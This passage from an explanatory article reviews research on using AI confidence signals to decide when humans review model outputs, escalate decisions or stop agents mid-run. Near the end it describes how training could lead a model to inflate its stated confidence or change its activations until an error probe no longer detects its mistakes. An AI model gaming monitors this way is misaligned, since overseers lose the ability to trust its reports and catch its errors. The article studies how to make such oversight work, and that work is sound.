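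That is a good signal. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, its AUROC is 0.88, and many of the stated confidences in earlier experiments were closer to 0.6 or 0.7. At an AUROC of 0.70, catching 80% of the errors means flagging 54% of the right answers as well:

| AUROC | Errors per 1,000 | Items flagged | Errors among flagged | Errors among the rest | Total cost | Cost with no review |
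|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 100 | 260 | 31% | 2.7% | 660 | 2,000 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 566 | 14% | 4.6% | 966 | 2,000 |
| 0.88 | 10 | 206 | 4% | 0.3% | 246 | 200 |

With the weaker signal, flagging is barely cheaper than reviewing everything. In the last row, the signal is good but the model makes only ten errors, so most flags are false alarms and reviewing the flagged items costs more than ignoring them. A cut-off that saves money with one model can therefore lose money with a more accurate one, even if the AUROC stays the same.

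All of this assumes perfect reviewers. If the reviewer's answer replaces the model's and is right with probability *h*, review pays only when

$$p<h-\frac{r}{e}$$

With *h* = 0.9 and the same costs, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.85. If *h* is below *p*, review does harm even when it is free.

### Questions that reviewers also get wrong

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered expert knowledge, facts from the web, long documents and the detection of deception. To measure the model's confidence, they averaged the confidence it stated over 20 samples and recalibrated the result on separate questions.

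On the test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time. Using confidence to choose between the two raised accuracy to 69.3%. The human majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy to about 78%. Choosing by confidence achieved almost none of that gain because confidence was distributed similarly over the model's right and wrong answers.

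The results were worse on the questions where the model was least confident, which are the ones that would normally go to a human reviewer. On these, unaided people scored 28.4% and GPT-5-mini scored 37.7%. Showing people the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, raised their score to 38.3%. This was 0.6 points above the model's score, a difference of less than one question in a test set of 122. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where people's scores rose by 17.4 points. The 5.3-point rise on questions it had answered incorrectly was not statistically significant, so people were mainly adopting the model's correct suggestions rather than catching its errors.

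These reviewers were not specialists, and some questions were at graduate level. A chemist checking chemistry answers would have a higher *h*. But the experiment shows that a signal's AUROC isn't enough to predict whether review will help, because questions that are hard for the model are often hard for the reviewer too.

### Margins in content moderation

A content moderation test comes closer to a real review queue. Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr, asked nine models whether posts and short videos broke content rules (*LLM Performance Predictors*, 2026). The models answered with a single digit that stood for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "the rule doesn't cover this". Cases that get the last two answers can go to different people. For example, a video with a missing transcript can go to a more experienced reviewer, while a case where the rule is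 unclear can go to someone who can improve the rule.

In tests by Bachar and colleagues, the gap between the two highest token probabilities separated right from wrong decisions with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 on English texts and 0.63 to 0.85 on videos in 12 languages. The probability of the top answer did almost exactly as well. They reported only direct answers because written reasoning inflated the models' confidence.

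They trained a small statistical model to predict errors from token probabilities, stated confidence and the two inconclusive answers together, then removed one group of inputs at a time. Removing the token probabilities raised costs most for most models, while removing stated confidence raised them by roughly 5 to 15%. Stated confidence therefore added information, but they did not test it on its own, so the results don't show how well it would perform alone. The combined score had a higher AUROC than the margin for all seven models tested on text, but for only five of nine on video.

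The reported savings need correcting. For GPT-4o-mini on text, the total cost reportedly fell from $127 without review to $38 when reviewers checked 148 of about 900 decisions. The $127 covers 150 errors, or about $0.85 each. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 64% of that, or $0.54, so the 148 reviews alone would cost $80. The reported total is lower because their formula subtracts the cost of an error whenever a reviewer catches one, even though it never added that cost.

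Counting each caught error once gives a total of about $123, a saving of $4. The small saving is unsurprising because a review that costs 64% as much as an error saves money only on answers with less than a 36% chance of being right, and few systems would need reviewers at that price. Bachar and colleagues used the cut-off that was best for the faulty total, so a different one might save more.

The mistake matters less for comparing signals. The published totals imply that the combined score caught about 100 of GPT-4o-mini's errors in 148 reviews, while the margin alone took 331 reviews to catch about 103. A platform with more serious errors would benefit a good deal from that difference.

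### Leaving the decision to the model

An operator can also ask the model when to involve a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. The prompt stated how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases (for example, 91%). The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

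Without any mention of costs, the models had very different escalation thresholds. The accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. By the threshold formula, GPT-5-mini acted as if an error cost twice as much as a review, and Llama 4 Maverick as if it cost 12 times as much. Model size did not predict the threshold, since GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

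If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should escalate when its confidence is below 75%. Telling the model how much worse an error is than an escalation helped mainly when it could also reason. Qwen3.5-9B made the choice with the lower expected loss in 62% of cases at baseline, 64% when the prompt gave this information, and 79% when the model also reasoned at length. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% with both changes.

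Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples raised its score to 100%, even for film preferences, which were not in the training data. But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure, so the model had learned to multiply an error rate by a cost. Without that figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

In real use, nobody supplies that figure, and the models' own estimates were poor. They were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimates were close on average (80% against an actual 78%), but they were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

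*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can ignore penalties even when the right choice requires no estimate. In the strictest condition, the penalty for consulting an expert was so large that a correct expert answer scored fewer points than a wrong answer of the model's own. Seven open models still asked for help in 21 to 94% of cases. The penalty had little influence on whether they asked, but they asked more often when their confidence was low, so the confidence signal did affect the decision.

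In a separate test with eight models, You et al. replaced each model's own decision with an external rule that compared expected scores, which gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. A rule that used only the model's average accuracy gained just as much as one that used its stated confidence on each question, so the improvement came from applying the scoring penalties correctly.

### Probes on judge models

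Model judges are a natural place for triage, because developers use them to grade far more text than people could read. Radharapu and colleagues, whose sampling experiments showed how agreement depends on temperature, also trained linear probes on the judges' activations at the last token. The probe's target was whether the verdict was right. These are some of the expected calibration errors:

| Test set | Judge | Stated confidence | Sample agreement | Probe |
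|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE Correctness | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| RewardBench | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes were trained on other PPE questions but not on the other two datasets. They used about a tenth as much computation as repeated sampling. On RewardBench, which is easier, their confidence estimates were too low. Stated confidence did better there because the judges, like Cacioli's flat model, nearly always expressed high confidence and were nearly always right.

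Verdicts with high probe confidence were right more often than verdicts with high stated confidence, but there were fewer of them, so a review queue based on the probes would send more work to reviewers. No human reviewers took part in the study, and these figures measure calibration, not how well the probes would pick out errors.

### A gate on brain scans

Sometimes no confidence threshold works. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight open vision models whether single slices from brain MRI scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. Of the 3,888 slices, 1,206 came from patients after treatment for glioma, a kind of brain tumour, and the rest from healthy volunteers. A system with a confidence gate would act on answers whose stated confidence exceeded a threshold and refer the others to a clinician.

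The researchers tried every possible cut-off, using the correct labels. On the patients' slices, no cut-off for any model brought the error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. Recalibration can't fix this because it doesn't reorder the answers.

The models were weak at the task, with an average of sensitivity and specificity no higher than 66% on patients. A weak model with a good confidence signal would still have some answers worth accepting, but Gemma-4-12B's average stated confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers of the same type. Pooled over patients and volunteers, it was 0.969 when the model correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it did so wrongly. For "no tumour" answers, the average was 0.905 whether they were right or wrong.

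The signal's usefulness therefore depends on who is being scanned. Suppose Gemma gave exactly those averages every time, and a hospital accepted answers with confidence above 0.95 and referred the rest. It would accept every "tumour" answer and refer every "no tumour" answer. Among the patients, "tumour" was usually the more reliable answer. Among healthy volunteers, every "tumour" answer is wrong, so the hospital would accept all the errors and refer all the correct answers. The actual correlation between Gemma's confidence and its correctness on the volunteers was −0.82.

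A test on healthy people could also make a dangerous model look safe. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% target on the volunteers without referring anything, because it rarely reported a tumour. But it missed 58% of patients' slices with marked tumour or treatment damage.

The experiment is limited because it used single slices, whereas clinicians read whole scans. The patients' images also had the skull removed while the volunteers' did not, so the two groups differed in more than disease. The labels came from outlines on a combination of scan types, some of which may not show the abnormality. Still, a threshold that passes a test in one population needs to be tested again in any other.

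### Stopping an agent midway

A person overseeing an agent that works through many steps, such as web searches or commands, would like to know early if a run is going wrong. Calibrated confidence at every step would not be enough, because the chance that a whole run is right also depends on whether errors tend to occur in the same runs. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and reports 95% confidence in each. If errors are independent, all ten steps are right in about 60% of runs. If the errors all occur in the same runs, all ten are right in 95% of runs.

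Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that step errors depend on one another in runs of up to 50 steps by four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs.

Activations can contain more information about whether a task will succeed than token probabilities do. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026), three coding models worked for up to ten turns on tasks in Bash, SQL and Python. One method averaged the activations at the end of each action and trained a probe to predict success. Another measured how the activations changed between steps. The better of the two had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84 across the nine combinations of model and task. A score based on how token confidence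 changed over the run had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.80, and average token probability was often close to chance.

Choosing the better of two methods after the fact slightly inflates the result, but the action probe alone still beat the token-based score in eight of the nine cases. There was no comparison with stated confidence. More importantly for oversight, the probe averaged over all the actions in a finished run, so a supervisor can use it to choose which results to check, but it has not been shown to help them decide when to stop a run in progress.

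*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether confidence signals predict success before a run ends. Five open models, the largest with a trillion parameters, searched the web to answer hard research questions and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. At the end of a run, this number separated success from failure with an average AUROC of 0.85, better than any measure based on token probabilities. Halfway through, no signal averaged above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining several signals didn't help.

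The researchers attribute this to agents repeatedly changing direction. In BrowseComp, the benchmark with the longest runs, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per run. Low confidence halfway through a run may apply to a search the agent is about to abandon. Confidence became more closely related to success after the last change of direction, but those steps are also nearer the end of the run, so some of that improvement might have occurred anyway.

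In their data, a rule that predicted failure whenever confidence was below 80 at the halfway point caught 62% of the failures, and 68% of the runs it flagged did fail, compared with an average failure rate of 62%. In 1,000 such runs, stopping every flagged run would end about 565 of them, including roughly 180 that would have succeeded, which is nearly half of all the successful runs. Stopping the same number at random would end about 215 successful ones. At the end of the run, the same cut-off flagged about 300 runs, of which only about 15 had succeeded.

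For research tasks, it is better to let the agent finish and restart it if its final confidence is low. Li and colleagues compared this with making the agent pause and reconsider whenever its confidence drops. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models they tested, on all three benchmarks.

Waiting for a more informative confidence signal is acceptable when an agent only reads web pages, but an agent that deletes files or sends payments may do damage before that signal arrives. Confidence at the halfway point was more useful on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks where earlier actions constrain later ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. That is still too weak to be the only safeguard for irreversible actions, so it would be safer to require approval for them whatever the agent's confidence. Li and colleagues used only signals from the output, so it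 is still an open question whether activation probes would do better on half-finished runs.

### One sentence of doubt

A supervisor might hope to make an agent more careful by giving it a warning. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested how inserted statements of confidence or doubt affect nine open reasoning models. They stopped each model at the end of its reasoning, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and then let it answer or call a tool for help.

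The sentence expressing doubt led to more tool calls than the sentence expressing confidence in all 18 combinations of model and task, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. But a median of only 42% of the changed decisions were correct, meaning that the model switched to seeking help on a question it had failed alone or to answering alone on one it had answered correctly. Choosing the changes at random would have lowered this share by about two points.

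The inserted sentence was unrelated to whether the answer was right, so it could improve the decisions only if the model ignored it when following it would make the decision worse, which the models mostly failed to do. Without the sentence, the models had some idea of when they needed help and asked for it a median of 5.6 points more often on questions they would fail, but the sentence largely overrode this tendency.

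Together with the steering experiments on abstention, this suggests that expressed confidence can control what a model does next even when it is not well founded. A warning that appeared only when a reliable probe detected a likely error might still work well, because the models would follow it. A confident phrase in a retrieved document or another agent's message might also stop a model from asking for help, although Saxena and Upadhyay tested only sentences inside the model's own reasoning.

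### How people read a model's confidence

Most people see no confidence score and judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The 301 participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not the model's own probabilities, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

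| Model | Questions | AUROC, model's probability | AUROC, people's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models are old. The researchers also chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which probably made the models' probabilities look more informative than they would on an ordinary set of questions. But the explanations still left out much of the information in the probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

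People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

In another experiment, the explanations began by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and people rated its answers as more likely to be right when the wording was more confident. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's probability. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This result was simulated from existing data, with cut-offs chosen to suit those data, so matching the wording to the probability in a live system might help less.

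Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but did not make their own answers more accurate. When they answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answers, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. Participants had no source to consult or expert to ask, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did little to help them find a better one.

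Displays of uncertainty can discourage people from looking for errors. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking the uncertain tokens in an answer made people agree with the model more often without making them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertainty about whole relations, a coarser unit, led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have taken the marks to mean that someone had already checked the answer.

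*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar result from a trial in which 400 people answered law-school reasoning questions and estimated quantities from images. In some conditions, highlighting uncertain tokens or showing a standing disclaimer reduced their reliance on wrong advice. Neither generally made people better at following good advice while rejecting bad advice, and some participants grew more confident after a poor decision.

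### Errors that no threshold catches

If 30 of the 100 errors in the example at the start were confident misconceptions, no practical cut-off would flag them, and hiring more reviewers for the flagged answers wouldn't help. It would help to check a random sample of the unflagged answers. If 2.7% of those are wrong, a sample of 100 contains two or three errors on average, so repeated samples would eventually show if the error rate had doubled. They would also show if the signal had drifted because the questions or the model had changed.

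Training can also make a signal less reliable. If a company rewards a model for sending fewer cases to reviewers, raising its stated confidence may be easier for the model to learn than making fewer errors, and stated confidence would then no longer reliably indicate accuracy. Rewards that penalise confident errors, such as RLCR's, reduce the incentive to inflate stated confidence. If developers used a probe's output as a training target, the model's activations could change until the probe no longer detected errors that the model still made. This argument is based on how optimisation works, not on experimental results, but it is a good reason to keep at least one signal out of training and use it only for checking.

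Finally, the operator may not be able to obtain the signal. A moderation service that relied on GPT-4o's margins, as Bachar and colleagues did, could not use the same method with GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't return token probabilities. It would have to switch to stated confidence or repeated samples and fit new thresholds on labelled cases. Providers could run probes on their own models and return the score with each answer, but customers would depend on a score they could not recompute and would need their own labelled cases to check its reliability.
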